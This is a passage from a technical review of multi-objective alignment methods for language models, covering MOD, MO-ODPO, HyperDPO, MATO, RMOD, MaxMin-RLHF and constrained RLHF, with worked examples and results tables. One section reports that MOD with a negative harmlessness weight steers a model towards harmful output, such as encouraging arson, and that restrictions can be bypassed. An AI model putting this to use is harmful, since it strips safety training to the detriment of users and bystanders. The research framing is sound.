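1. Train one model per objective, all with the same reference model π₀ and optimisation strength λ. Ideally, model i gives response y the probability πᵢ(y) = π₀(y) · exp(λ·rᵢ(y)) / Zᵢ.
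2. Raise each model's probability to the power of its weight, and multiply the results. The product is π₀(y)^(w₁ + … + wₙ) · exp(λ · Σ wᵢ·rᵢ(y)), divided by a combination of the Zᵢ.
3. The weights sum to 1, so the first factor is just π₀(y). The divisor is the same for every response to a prompt, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

The remaining expression, π₀(y) · exp(λ · Σ wᵢ·rᵢ(y)) / Z, is the optimum for the weighted sum. The calculation uses no reward models because the specialised models already contain information about the rewards.

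The table shows the result for the lock example with λ = 10. The rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness were (0.9, 0.2) for full instructions (A), (0.5, 0.5) for the middle answer (B) and (0.2, 0.9) for a near-refusal (C).

| Model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 98.1% | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Harmlessness only | 0.1% | 1.8% | 98.1% |
| Product at (0.5, 0.5) | 38.4% | 23.3% | 38.4% |
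| Product at (0.6, 0.4) | 64.6% | 19.5% | 15.9% |
| Coin flip between the two models | 49.1% | 1.8% | 49.1% |

The two products match the models that training on the weighted sum would produce. Flipping a coin to decide which model answers almost never gives B, whereas the product favours responses to which neither model gives a very low probability.

Nobody can list every possible response, so MOD applies the same product to the next token, chooses the token with the highest score and repeats. This is an approximation, and it can fail when the models give the same opening a high probability but it leads to a different response in each. Suppose a better middle answer has rewards of (0.6, 0.6) and starts with "Locks", while A and C both start with "You". Over whole responses, equal weights make the middle answer the most probable, at 45%, with A and C at 27% each. But both specialised models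 give "You" a probability of 95%, one because it leads to A and the other because it leads to C. MOD therefore writes "You" and can no longer produce the middle answer. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working token by token may reduce performance.

In experiments with Llama-2-7B, MOD generally did better than averaging parameters. With equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, its overall reward was 12.8% higher. Training directly on the weighted sum did better than MOD at balancing harmlessness with humour.

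The models don't need to be the same size, as long as they divide text into the same tokens. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter model for coding with two 13-billion-parameter models, one for safety and one for general quality. The table lists the weights in that order.

| Model or weights | Programming problems solved | Maths problems solved | Toxic outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 41.7% | 33% | 5% |
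| Safety model | 26.2% | 45.5% | 0% |
| General model | 27.4% | 49.5% | 1.1% |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.34) | 22.0% | 48.5% | 0.01% |
| (0.57, 0.1, 0.33) | 35.4% | 49% | 0.63% |
| (0.75, 0.1, 0.15) | 45.1% | 44% | 0.58% |

The combination was worse at programming than any of its three components when the weights were nearly equal, but better than the coding model alone when that model had a weight of 0.75. A user who chose equal weights as a neutral default would have got a model that was bad at programming.

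### Training one model to use the weights

A developer can also train a single model that takes the weights as an input. Training uses many different weight vectors, and each one determines which responses count as good. The model can then adjust its responses to weights that weren't used in training, at least if they resemble ones that were.

Rewards-in-Context, one of the earlier methods of this kind, puts the desired reward for each objective in the prompt instead of a weight. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) says the model learns by imitating example responses, and then the best of its own. Conditional Language Policy, a hybrid method, averages parameters as a rewarded soup does, but trains them together on random weight vectors so that the averages work well. It can also add the weights to the prompt.

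*HyperDPO*, by Ren, Xiao and colleagues, gives the language model the weights through a block of eight trainable "virtual tokens" rather than as text. Two small networks turn the weight vector into a grid of numbers, which multiplies this block. The model processes the result before the prompt, so a small change in the weights produces a small change in the input. During training, the method draws random weight vectors and applies DPO to a fixed dataset, with a separate loss for each objective.

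The main benefit is speed. For a 7-billion-parameter model with two objectives, HyperDPO took 2.4 hours to produce a front of 11 points, compared with 4.8 hours for parameter averaging and 26.2 hours for separate training. Its hypervolume was 0.16885, about the same as separate training's 0.16873 and higher than parameter averaging's 0.14270. However, these hypervolumes measure how well the models predicted people's recorded choices, not how much the models' own answers changed with the weights.

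Developers can also leave the optimisation strength open. By the formula for π*, multiplying the square roots of the reference model's and the trained model's probabilities gives the optimum for half the original λ. In the lock example with weights of (0.6, 0.4), halving λ from 10 to 5 lowers the probability of full instructions from 65% to 49%. *COS-DPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), the renamed final version of the paper, proves the equivalent result for its own loss. This adjustment changes the strength of all the objectives by the same factor, so the paper also proposes a model that takes a separate strength for each objective as an input.

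### How MO-ODPO trains

HyperDPO's fixed dataset may contain few responses like the ones the model itself writes. Gupta and colleagues avoid this problem by training on the model's own responses. Their method, Multi-Objective Online DPO (MO-ODPO), repeats these steps for each prompt:

1. Draw a random weight vector and round the weights to one decimal place.
2. Write the weights in front of the prompt, for example "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2".
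3. Let the model write two responses to the combined text.
4. Score both responses with a reward model for each objective. The reward models see the original prompt without the weights.
5. Calculate each response's weighted sum. Label the response with the higher sum y₊ and the other y₋.
6. Update the model to lower the DPO loss, −log σ(β · [log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋))]), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

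The loss falls when the model makes y₊ more likely relative to y₋ than the reference model does. With weights of (0.8, 0.2), response A scores 0.76 and response C scores 0.34, so A is preferred and serves as y₊. With (0.2, 0.8), the scores are reversed and C is y₊. The same pair trains the model to favor A under the first weights and C under the second, so the model has to use the weights to reduce its loss.

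But the label doesn't record how large the difference was. A beats C whether helpfulness has a weight of 0.6 or 0.9, so this pair can't help the model learn to distinguish those two requests. For that, the model needs pairs such as A and the earlier response F, where the preference changes at a weight of 2/3. A model that rarely writes responses like F may learn to switch between extremes but learn little about the trade-offs in between.

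The distribution of the random weights used in training also affects how well the model learns those trade-offs. When Gupta and colleagues trained a model for helpfulness and harmlessness mostly on extreme weights, it could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. In summarisation, a model trained mostly on nearly equal weights produced much the same trade-off whatever the user requested. Drawing the weights uniformly worked best for the first task, and slightly favouring extreme weights worked best for the second.

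Gupta and colleagues compared MO-ODPO with other steerable methods on both tasks, using small versions of Google's PaLM 2 and about the same amount of compute for each method. At 11 weight vectors, MO-ODPO produced a better front than rewarded soups, Rewards-in-Context and reinforcement learning with the weights in the prompt. Gupta and colleagues claim in their abstract that MO-ODPO dominates existing baselines, but averaging the parameters of two models, each trained with online DPO on a single objective, achieved the highest score on each reward. They judged the intermediate trade-offs from this averaging to be worse than MO-ODPO's, because each specialised model did poorly on the other objective.

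A language model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, also compared responses generated with weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). MO-ODPO's win rate was 3% to 15% higher than the other methods'. Its lead was smallest over reinforcement learning that had the weights in the prompt, so part of its advantage probably comes from conditioning on the weights rather than from DPO.

*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also puts the weights in front of the prompt, but makes them targets for the model's average rewards. Training maximises the weighted sum while penalising the distance between those averages and the weights. A user who requests (0.5, 0.5) is therefore asking for average rewards of about 0.5 on each objective. Always giving answer B would meet this target exactly, although a weighted sum never selects B. Users may find a target easier to understand than an exchange rate, but it makes sense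 only if the rewards have comparable scales. The penalty can also discourage improvement, because rewards of (0.55, 0.55) are further from the target than (0.5, 0.5). He and colleagues allow some distance before the penalty applies. They report better control than with rewarded soups or Rewards-in-Context, including for weights the model hadn't seen in training.

### Steering a model without training it

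All of these methods need new training when someone adds an objective. Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, present a method that needs neither training nor reward models. A user describes each objective in words, such as "use concise language", and supplies initial weights. The method then runs the same model several times with different instructions, treating each prompted version much as MOD treats a specialised model. For each new token, it does the following:

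1. Estimate how well the text so far meets each objective. A token's reward on objective k is β · log(πₖ/π₀), where πₖ is the token's probability with the description of that objective in the prompt and π₀ is its probability without it. Adding these rewards over the text gives a running total, Rₖ.
2. Multiply each initial weight by exp(−Rₖ/τ), and rescale the weights to sum to 1. Objectives that are falling behind get more weight. A larger τ keeps the weights closer to the user's.
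3. Raise each prompted version's probabilities for the next token to the power of its new weight, and multiply them. Multiply the result by the probabilities from a prompt that contains all the objectives and the initial weights.
4. Amplify the difference between this distribution and the unprompted model's in a series of small updates (80 in the main experiments), then draw the next token.

The first step inverts the π* formula to estimate a reward. If a prompted model were the optimum for some reward, the logarithm of its probability ratio would give that reward, up to a constant. A prompted model is only a rough substitute for a trained one, but Luo and colleagues found that these estimates rose with quality scores from language-model judges.

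Because of the second step, the user's weights set how far one objective can get ahead before the other gets more weight, rather than a fixed exchange rate between them. Suppose a user asks for (0.8, 0.2) and τ is 1. If the running total for the first objective is ahead by 1, the weights become (0.60, 0.40). If it is ahead by 2, they become (0.35, 0.65), so the objective the user cared about less now has more weight.

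Luo and colleagues tested MATO on 945 queries, each with four equally weighted preferences, and used GPT-4o to judge whether responses met them. Qwen3-8B met all four preferences in 43% of responses without instructions, 70% with the preferences in the prompt and 75% with MATO. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 34%, 66% and 73%. Most of the improvement therefore came from putting the preferences in the prompt. In a test on a much smaller model, adjusting the weights added little, as 27% of responses met all four preferences with adjustment and 26% with fixed weights.

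### What each method requires

| Method | Models to train | Access needed at use | Cost at use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | One per objective | Parameters of every model, with a shared architecture and origin | One model, plus a new average for each weight vector |
| MOD | One per objective | Token probabilities from every model, with a shared vocabulary | Every model runs for every token |
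| Rewards-in-Context, MO-ODPO | One | The prompt | One model |
| HyperDPO | One | The model's input layer | One model and a few extra input tokens |
| MATO | None | Token probabilities from one model | One run per objective and two more for every token, plus the updates |

Luo and colleagues measured training and generation times on Qwen3-8B. Rewards-in-Context took 3.4 hours to train and 0.05 seconds to generate each token, while MOD took 131 hours and 0.12 seconds. MATO needed no training but took 0.16 seconds per token, or 0.12 to 0.15 seconds with its runs in parallel. A 500-token answer would take about 25 seconds with Rewards-in-Context and 80 seconds with MATO without parallel runs.

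The best choice depends on how often the weights change. Averaging parameters suits a company that wants one setting for each product, because it can compute the average once and then run an ordinary model. Averaging is awkward for a service where every user has different weights, since each request needs its own average. Gupta and colleagues give this as a reason to put the weights in the prompt instead. MATO is useful when the objectives themselves keep changing, or when there is no training data.

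### How closely behaviour follows the request

A steerable model's behaviour should change steadily as the weights change, and in a way that people would recognise. Luo and colleagues tested for steady change by moving the weight from helpfulness to humour in six settings. The trained methods, including Rewards-in-Context and MOD, produced smooth, well-spaced fronts. Writing the weights in an ordinary prompt gave high rewards but poorly spaced results, so a model that hasn't been trained to use numerical weights may respond to "be funny" but not reliably to "40% funny". MATO's results were better spaced than those of the other untrained methods, and its rewards stayed high.

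Smooth fronts don't prove that users get what they asked for. Luo and colleagues scored responses with the same reward models used in training, and found that trained methods were more likely to exploit weaknesses in those reward models without producing meaningful answers. Moving the weight could then just change which reward model the answers exploited. The tests by Gupta and colleagues are stronger evidence because they used a separate judge, but they covered only two weight vectors, both far from the middle.

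Individual answers can also differ from what the weights suggest. Gupta and colleagues asked several models how to use a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller, with weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness. The model trained by reinforcement learning explained how to create a false résumé. The model trained with MO-ODPO advised against the plan and listed its risks. Gupta and colleagues consider this a good balance, though a user who wanted the weights taken literally might say they had failed to steer the model. They accept that weights can guide a model's behaviour without guaranteeing it.

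### Someone still has to supply the weights

With a steerable model, someone still has to choose the weights when the model is used. Luo and colleagues explicitly do not address how to infer a user's preferences. Users may not know their weights any better than the developer does, and estimating the weights from users' choices brings back the problems of noisy answers and untested trade-offs.

Steerable models make it practical to use an easier approach, in which a user compares several answers to the same question, generated with different weights, and picks the one they like. Roijers and colleagues described this as the decision support scenario. Developers can do the same on a larger scale by testing many weight vectors on real prompts before choosing a default.

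A more serious problem is that users may deliberately choose weights that produce harmful answers. In the lock example, a user who puts all the weight on helpfulness gets full instructions 98% of the time at λ = 10. Shi and colleagues showed that MOD can go further, because its formula still works when one weight is negative, as long as the weights sum to 1. A negative weight steers the model away from that objective. With weights of 5 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness, the harmlessness score fell to −14.88, compared with −8.26 when all the weight was on helpfulness, and the model gave an encouraging answer to a question about arson. It had never been trained to be harmful, but a model trained for harmlessness also contains the information needed to do the opposite.

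A developer therefore has good reason to let users set the weights on style but not the weight on harmlessness. The developer could fix that weight and let users divide the rest, or set a floor on harmlessness that no request can override. If the weights are written in the prompt, either restriction has to be enforced outside it, because users could otherwise type in their own weights. Anyone who has the specialised models used in MOD or rewarded soups can ignore the restriction and run the helpfulness model alone.

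## Optimising for the worst case when no weights can be defended

If the users of a steerable model don't know their weights and the developer can't justify a default, the developer can optimise for the least favourable weights, an approach called worst-case or maximin optimisation. Son and colleagues apply it while the model writes, in a method called Robust Multi-Objective Decoding (RMOD; ICLR 2026). One of their aims is for the model to consider safety throughout a response without becoming so cautious that it gives no information.

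RMOD doesn't require anyone to choose weights, but scores on different objectives must be comparable, which matters less for a fixed weighted sum.

### A game against the weights

RMOD is a form of guided decoding that treats the choice of the next block of text as a game between two players. One picks π, the probability of each possible block. The other picks the weights that hurt π most:

max over π, min over w, of λ · Σ w_g·V_g(π) − KL(π ‖ π₀).

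V_g(π) is the expected reward on objective g if π generates the next block and the reference model π₀ generates the rest. For any given π, the worst-case weights put all the weight on the objective with the lowest expected reward. RMOD therefore maximises the lowest expected reward minus the usual penalty for diverging from the reference model.

In the problem as written, the model is chosen first, then the weights that are worst for it. The problem is easier to solve if the weights are chosen first, and the lock example shows when the order can be swapped. The rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness were (0.9, 0.2) for full instructions (A), (0.5, 0.5) for the middle answer (B) and (0.2, 0.9) for a near-refusal (C). The KL penalty is left out for now.

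If the model must commit to one response before the weights are chosen, its best choice is B, which guarantees 0.5. If the weights are chosen first, the model can always get at least 0.55, because A and C both score 0.55 at equal weights and one of them scores more at any other weights. Choosing first therefore lowers the model's guaranteed score by 0.05. But if the model can flip a coin between A and C, it averages 0.55 on each objective and so 0.55 under any weights, which means choosing first no longer lowers the score it can guarantee.

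John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928, and Maurice Sion later generalised it. Under the theorem, the order in which the players choose doesn't matter if both choose from suitable convex sets and the payoff is concave in the maximising player's choice and convex in the minimising player's. RMOD meets these conditions because the model can mix blocks in any proportion, the weighted sum is linear in π and in w, and subtracting the KL divergence keeps the payoff concave in π.

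### Solving for the weights

Once the weights come first, the best π follows from the formula for π*. That derivation also showed that the highest achievable payoff is log Z, so the worst-case weights are the ones that minimise

log Z(w) = log Σ_z π₀(z) · exp(λ · Σ w_g·V_g(z)),

where the outer sum runs over all possible blocks z. The exponent is linear in w, and the logarithm of a sum of such exponentials is convex, so a search that keeps moving downhill will find the lowest point. The search is also small. With ten objectives it involves only nine free numbers, while π has a probability for every possible block.

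The slope of log Z with respect to w_g is λ · V_g(π), where π is the model's best response to the weights. If two objectives both have positive weight and one has a higher expected reward, moving weight from that one to the other would reduce log Z, so the weights aren't yet the worst ones. At the solution, all objectives with positive weight therefore have the same expected reward, and those with zero weight have at least that expected reward.

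In practice nobody can sum over every block, so RMOD works with a sample:

1. The reference model writes K candidate blocks of B tokens each.
2. The value functions score every block on every objective.
3. Starting from equal weights, the algorithm makes a fixed number of small updates. Each one shrinks a weight more if its objective contributes more to the weighted value of the sampled blocks, so weight moves towards objectives that are doing badly.
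4. The algorithm keeps the block with the highest weighted value, adds it to the text and returns to step 1.

The last step keeps the top block, whereas the theory calls for drawing one at random from π. This saves computation but loses the mixing that made the expected rewards equal. It also means that small errors can change which block is kept when two nearly tie. *Swiss-Knife* (2026), which proposes combining pairwise comparisons instead, claims to prove that choosing the top-scoring candidate can be arbitrarily sensitive to a contaminated reward.

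### Adding a constant changes the answer

Suppose the reference model proposes two equally likely blocks, with values (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4). Under equal weights, the first block scores higher, 0.50 to 0.45. The second objective has the lower value in both blocks, so the worst-case weights are (0, 1), and under those weights the second block scores higher, 0.4 to 0.1.

Adding a constant to every score on the second objective does not change the choice under equal weights, because both totals rise by the same amount, but it completely changes the worst-case solution. The last two columns of the table show the limit of that solution as λ becomes very large.

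| Added to second objective | Values of the two blocks | Equal weights choose | Worst-case weights | Probability of first block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4) | First | (0, 1) | 0% |
| 0.4 | (0.9, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8) | First | (0.43, 0.57) | 43% |
| 0.9 | (0.9, 1.0) and (0.5, 1.3) | First | (1, 0) | 100% |

In the middle row, choosing the first block 43% of the time gives both objectives an expected value of 0.67. In the last row, the first objective is never higher than the second, so it gets all the weight.

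Worst-case optimisation has a serious problem with Bradley–Terry rewards, because their zero point is arbitrary. Adding a constant to a reward doesn't change which policy is best under fixed weights. But a worst-case rule compares the levels of different rewards, so an arbitrary constant can decide which objective the rule protects.

Developers can remove the constants by normalising. Son and colleagues did this for one of their datasets, using the mean and standard deviation of each reward over the reference model's responses. In the example, subtracting each objective's average over the two blocks gives (0.2, −0.15) and (−0.2, 0.15) in every row, so the constant no longer matters. But when rewards are normalised against the reference model, a score of zero means "as good as the reference model". The rule then protects whichever objective has improved least, and gives safety no extra weight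 if the reference model is dangerous to begin with. That may be reasonable, but developers are still deciding what matters when they choose the scale, even if they set no weights.

### What λ does

The optimisation strength λ affects both the worst-case weights and how far the model moves from the reference model. In the middle row of the table, the exact weights are (0.02, 0.98) at λ = 1 and (0.39, 0.61) at λ = 10, and they approach (0.43, 0.57) as λ grows. At a low λ, the model stays so close to the reference model that the second objective remains the lower one, so that objective gets nearly all the weight. At a higher λ, the model can raise the second objective until the two are equal, which requires more balanced weights.

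Son and colleagues report the opposite, that low values of λ spread the weights out and high values concentrate them on one objective. They saw this in tests with λ between 0.1 and 10. The likely reason is that the algorithm starts at equal weights and takes smaller steps when λ is low, so it may stop long before it reaches the exact solution. In practice, a low λ in RMOD behaves much like equal weights, and a high λ focuses on the lowest-scoring objective.

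### What the reward models measured

Son and colleagues tested RMOD on gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, with three datasets.

The RMOD experiments on HH, the helpfulness and harmlessness data, used 16 candidate blocks of 16 tokens. A response won if the lower of its two rewards was higher than the lower reward of the reference model's response to the same prompt. By this measure, RMOD outperformed other methods by up to 20%. Rewarded soups and multi-objective decoding, which combine separately trained models, did worse than guided decoding with equal weights.

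The second dataset, UltraFeedback, has more varied prompts. The five rewards came from ArmoRM and covered safety, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Safety had the lowest reward. Equal weights improved the other rewards at the expense of safety, while RMOD raised safety with limited losses elsewhere. RMOD had the highest worst-case reward at four of the five block sizes tested.

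With safety removed, RMOD also had a higher average than equal weights on every remaining reward. An exact search with equal weights would have the highest total, so it couldn't lose on all of them. The result must come from chance or from the approximations in guided decoding, such as value functions that assume the reference model will write the rest of the response. RMOD also had the higher total in one of the paper's HH examples. Asked for the ugliest part of its body, the model scored 1.88 for harmlessness and −0.35 for helpfulness with equal weights, and 1.41 and 1.15 with RMOD.

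In the third test, the model wrote one-sentence comments on situations from ValuePrism, a dataset about human values. Each reward was the probability that the comment supported a value such as autonomy, justice or compassion. Because these rewards are all probabilities, their levels are more comparable than those of two preference-trained scores. RMOD beat equal weights for every number of objectives up to ten, but both methods got worse as the number grew. With the values added in reverse order, the score with two objectives was lower than before, so part of the decline came from a few difficult values, not just from the number of objectives.

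### What GPT-4o measured

The value functions that guided RMOD were trained using the same reward models that scored these results, so the tests favoured RMOD. For HH, Son and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to rate harmlessness and helpfulness in separate calls, and calculated worst-case win rates from the ratings. The table shows both measures and generation time.

| Method | Worst-case reward | Win rate, GPT-4o | Seconds per 100 tokens |
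|---|---|---|---|
| RMOD | 1.27 | 59.1% | 3.28 |
| Guided decoding, equal weights | 1.12 | 57.6% | 3.14 |
| Model trained to imitate RMOD | 1.00 | 57.9% | 0.32 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 0.78 | 54.6% | 0.32 |
| DPO, equal weights | 0.39 | 52.8% | 0.32 |

RMOD's lead over equal weights shrinks to 1.5 percentage points, or about 15 of the 1,024 test prompts. If the two win rates were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4.3 points. Both methods answered the same prompts, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the lead would be statistically significant only if their outcomes differed on fewer than about 60 prompts. That is unlikely when they write different responses. The data therefore don't show that RMOD is better than equal weights in GPT-4o's judgement. RMOD's 6.3-point lead over DPO is too large to be chance.

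A further test raises doubts about the objective itself. It used the reward models directly to pick one of 16 complete responses per prompt, which avoids errors in the value functions. Picking by the lower of the two rewards, the rule designed for the worst case, won 52.6% of comparisons in GPT-4o's worst-case ratings. Picking by the equally weighted total won 57.0%, and picking by helpfulness alone, which ignores harmlessness, won 58.5%.

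Son and colleagues blame over-optimisation of the harmlessness reward model, since picking by harmlessness alone did worst, at 51.1%. The scales may also have contributed. The reward models scored harmlessness lower than helpfulness, so a worst-case rule concentrated on it. If GPT-4o rated most responses as harmless anyway, helpfulness was usually the lower of its two ratings, and RMOD prioritised the wrong objective by GPT-4o's standard.

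### What it costs

Finding the weights adds little time. RMOD took 4.5% longer per token than guided decoding with fixed weights, and the researchers found no significant difference on UltraFeedback. Most of RMOD's computation goes into writing and scoring 16 candidates, not into solving a maximin problem at every decoding step, which Luo and colleagues call computationally demanding. Handling the candidates makes RMOD about ten times slower than ordinary generation, whatever the weights. Training the value functions took about eight hours per pass through the data on a single GPU.

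The imitating model in the table avoids most of this. Son and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on RMOD's responses to 16,000 prompts, and the resulting model generates text at normal speed. Its GPT-4o win rate is statistically indistinguishable from RMOD's. Training fixes the trade-off, though, so changing the objectives means generating new responses and training again.

### Protecting groups of people

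Two earlier methods take the worst case over people instead of objectives. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, that society should maximise the welfare of whoever has the least. The method trains a separate reward model for each group of people, then optimises the language model to make the lowest group's average reward as high as possible.

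The groups don't need labels. The method assigns each annotator to whichever reward model best explains that person's choices, retrains each reward model on its own annotators and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It then trains the language model in rounds, each time on the reward of the group that is currently worst off.

The strongest evidence for the method is how poorly a single reward model can predict a smaller group's choices, which is the problem the method tries to fix. When Chakraborty and colleagues mixed two simulated groups equally, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70.4% accuracy. When the first group was ten times larger, accuracy on the second fell to 42.0%, worse than guessing. The next table shows how often trained models beat the original Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on the second group's preferences in three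 datasets.

| Dataset | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward, equal groups | One reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| P2 | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| P3 | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

The direction is consistent, but the test used only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 both simulated the annotators and judged the results. MaxMin-RLHF also seems to have learned from equally mixed groups, so the middle column is the fairer comparison, and the gains there are mostly small. *MPO* (2025), which proposes an alternative that needs less compute, criticises the method for unstable training and for the compute that several reward models require.

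*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) minimises the highest DPO loss of any group, which requires no reward models. The method is abbreviated to GRPO but is unrelated to the GRPO described earlier. After each example, the algorithm multiplies the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows with the loss, then rescales the weights. Groups with more weight have more influence on training. The algorithm also corrects for group size, so a small group's losses count as much as a large one's.

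"Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF" tests its method by training Gemma-2B to predict the most common answers to opinion surveys in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Over five runs, the method improved results for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. The prompt named the country, so the model could give a different answer for each one. The method therefore made up for uneven learning and didn't have to find one answer acceptable to everyone.

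MaxMin-RLHF compares average rewards from different reward models, so adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which group it helps. The other method uses the DPO loss, which depends only on differences between rewards, so constants cancel. But a group whose members choose inconsistently has a high loss even under a perfect model. If one group picks the same response 60% of the time in each comparison and another does so 90% of the time, their lowest possible losses are 0.67 and 0.33, so the first group keeps gaining weight even when the model has nothing more to learn about it.

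Neither method replaces RMOD, which protects objectives regardless of who values them. A group may care about several objectives, so protecting every group doesn't guarantee that every objective stays above a certain level.

### Worst cases among requested weights

The worst case can also guide the training of a steerable model. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) train one model to follow weights written in the prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Like Gupta and colleagues, they found that the random weights used in training matter. Training on mostly balanced weights worked well enough for harmlessness and helpfulness, but it made the front collapse for humour and helpfulness. More extreme weights restored it.

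Their method, MAESTRO, adjusts this distribution during training. It tests the current model on a sample of weight vectors, shifts the distribution towards those with low totals, and trains on weights drawn from the new distribution. Lee and colleagues report that it found the best front on most of their tasks after 8.95 GPU hours of training, less than half of what any other method in their comparison needed.

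A low total for a given set of weights doesn't always mean the model serves those weights badly. In the lock example, the best possible total is 0.9 for someone who cares about only one objective and 0.55 for someone who weights both equally. Even a perfect steerable model would therefore have its lowest total at equal weights. MAESTRO also requires the user to supply the weights, so it helps people with unusual preferences more than a developer who has no weights.

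### The lowest objective rules

A worst-case rule can give up any amount of one objective for a tiny gain on another. Suppose two blocks have values of (0.9, 0.10) and (0.5, 0.11). The worst-case weights are (0, 1), so the rule chooses the second block, giving up 0.4 on the first objective for 0.01 on the second. That 0.01 may be just an error in the value function. An objective that is hard to improve can therefore determine the model's behaviour without improving much, and one with noisy value estimates can make that behaviour random.

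The choice of objectives also matters more under a worst-case rule than under equal weights. Adding humour to helpfulness and harmlessness reduces the weight on each of those two from a half to a third if weights are equal, but under a worst-case rule humour gets all the weight whenever its score is lowest. A developer who uses such a rule should include only objectives that would deserve complete priority if they scored badly enough, so the developer still has to judge which objectives are important.

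### Giving up less of the average

Protecting the lowest objective usually reduces the average. In the first example, the worst-case choice lowers the mean of the two values from 0.50 to 0.45. Ramesh and colleagues admit that their own objective may be too conservative, and propose a parameter that trades worst-case performance against the average, but they leave open how to set it.

Luo and colleagues soften the worst case by tying it to the user's initial weights. The rule in MATO that gives more weight to objectives that have fallen behind is the exact solution of

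min over w of Σ w_k·R_k + τ · KL(w ‖ w_initial),

where R_k is the running total for objective k. As τ approaches zero, this becomes the pure worst case. On the lowest-rated of four preferences, Qwen3-8B averaged 3.23 out of 5 when the preferences were simply in the prompt and 3.42 with MATO. The whole method produced that gain, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. The softened version also needs initial weights, which a developer who turned to the worst case may not have.

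### An average can hide a bad response

All of these guarantees concern expected rewards. RMOD's is the narrowest, because it applies separately to each prompt and each block. MaxMin-RLHF averages over prompts, so it could leave a group with poor answers to one kind of question. But even for a single prompt, the exact solution to the lock example at a high λ is the even mixture of A and C, which almost never gives the balanced answer, B.

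Judging each response by the lower of its own rewards does select B. But this rule won only 52.6% of comparisons in the GPT-4o test, so it protects individual responses only as well as the reward models can identify the bad ones.

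## Using minimum levels and conditions in place of some weights

A worst-case rule gives full priority to whichever objective scores lowest, even if that score is already good enough. A developer can instead set a minimum level for one objective and maximise another subject to it. The first objective then has priority only until it reaches that minimum. Developers can also attach conditions to individual responses, such as giving no reward for a helpful answer that fails a safety check.

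### Why a floor can be easier to state

A weight sets an exchange rate between two objectives, while a minimum level of harmlessness involves only one. Colleagues can debate a rule such as "at most one answer in a thousand may explain how to break into a house", and testers can check it, without measuring helpfulness. A review published with the NeurIPS paper *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (2020) says that developers can usually build constraints into the reward, but specifying them directly is often much easier.

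### How training turns a floor into a weight

Write h(π) for a model's average helpfulness and s(π) for its average harmlessness. The developer wants to maximise h(π) subject to s(π) ≥ c, where c is the floor. The usual method combines the two in a function called the Lagrangian:

L(π, μ) = h(π) + μ · (s(π) − c).

The number μ, which can't be negative, is the Lagrange multiplier. Training looks for the model that makes L as high as possible when μ takes whatever value makes L lowest. This gives the model the developer wanted:

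1. If s(π) is below c, the bracket is negative, and a large enough μ makes L as low as you like. A model that breaks the floor therefore can't win.
2. If s(π) is above c, L is lowest at μ = 0, where it equals h(π). If s(π) is exactly c, the bracket is zero and L equals h(π) at any μ.
3. The winner is therefore the most helpful model that meets the floor.

For any fixed μ, the term −μc is a constant, so the model maximises the weighted sum h(π) + μ · s(π). Dividing this sum by 1 + μ gives weights of 1/(1 + μ) on helpfulness and μ/(1 + μ) on harmlessness. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which trains models that handle images as well as text, makes the same division. Training finds the multiplier μ, which acts as a weight that a developer would otherwise have to choose.

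Training alternates between improving the model and adjusting μ, which rises when harmlessness is below the floor c and falls when it is above. *Safe RLHF-V* multiplies μ by exp(α · μ · (c − s)), where s is a moving average of recent harmlessness scores and α is a learning rate. For example, if μ is 1, α is 0.5, s is 0.2 and c is 0.4, μ rises to 1.11.

A minimum level for harmlessness still works if the helpfulness reward changes scale, because μ adjusts. If a new reward model gave helpfulness scores ten times as large, a fixed weight on harmlessness would have a tenth of its former influence, while μ would rise to ten times its old value and leave the behaviour unchanged.

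The multiplier μ also gives the rate at which raising the floor reduces helpfulness. Raising the floor by 0.01 reduces helpfulness by about 0.01 · μ, so the developer can find out after training what trade-off the floor implied.

### Floors on the average and floors on every response

In the lock example, the rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness were (0.9, 0.2) for full instructions (A), (0.5, 0.5) for the middle answer (B) and (0.2, 0.9) for a near-refusal (C). Suppose average harmlessness must be at least 0.4, and leave out the penalty for moving away from the reference model. If the model answers A with probability p and C otherwise, the floor requires

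0.2p + 0.9(1 − p) ≥ 0.4,

so p can be at most 5/7, or 71%. Average helpfulness is then 0.70. Mixing A with B would meet the floor with A only a third of the time, for helpfulness of 0.63, so the best model never gives the middle answer.

A floor of 0.4 on every response, by contrast, rules out A, and B is the more helpful of the two responses left. Helpfulness falls to 0.50, but nobody gets full instructions.

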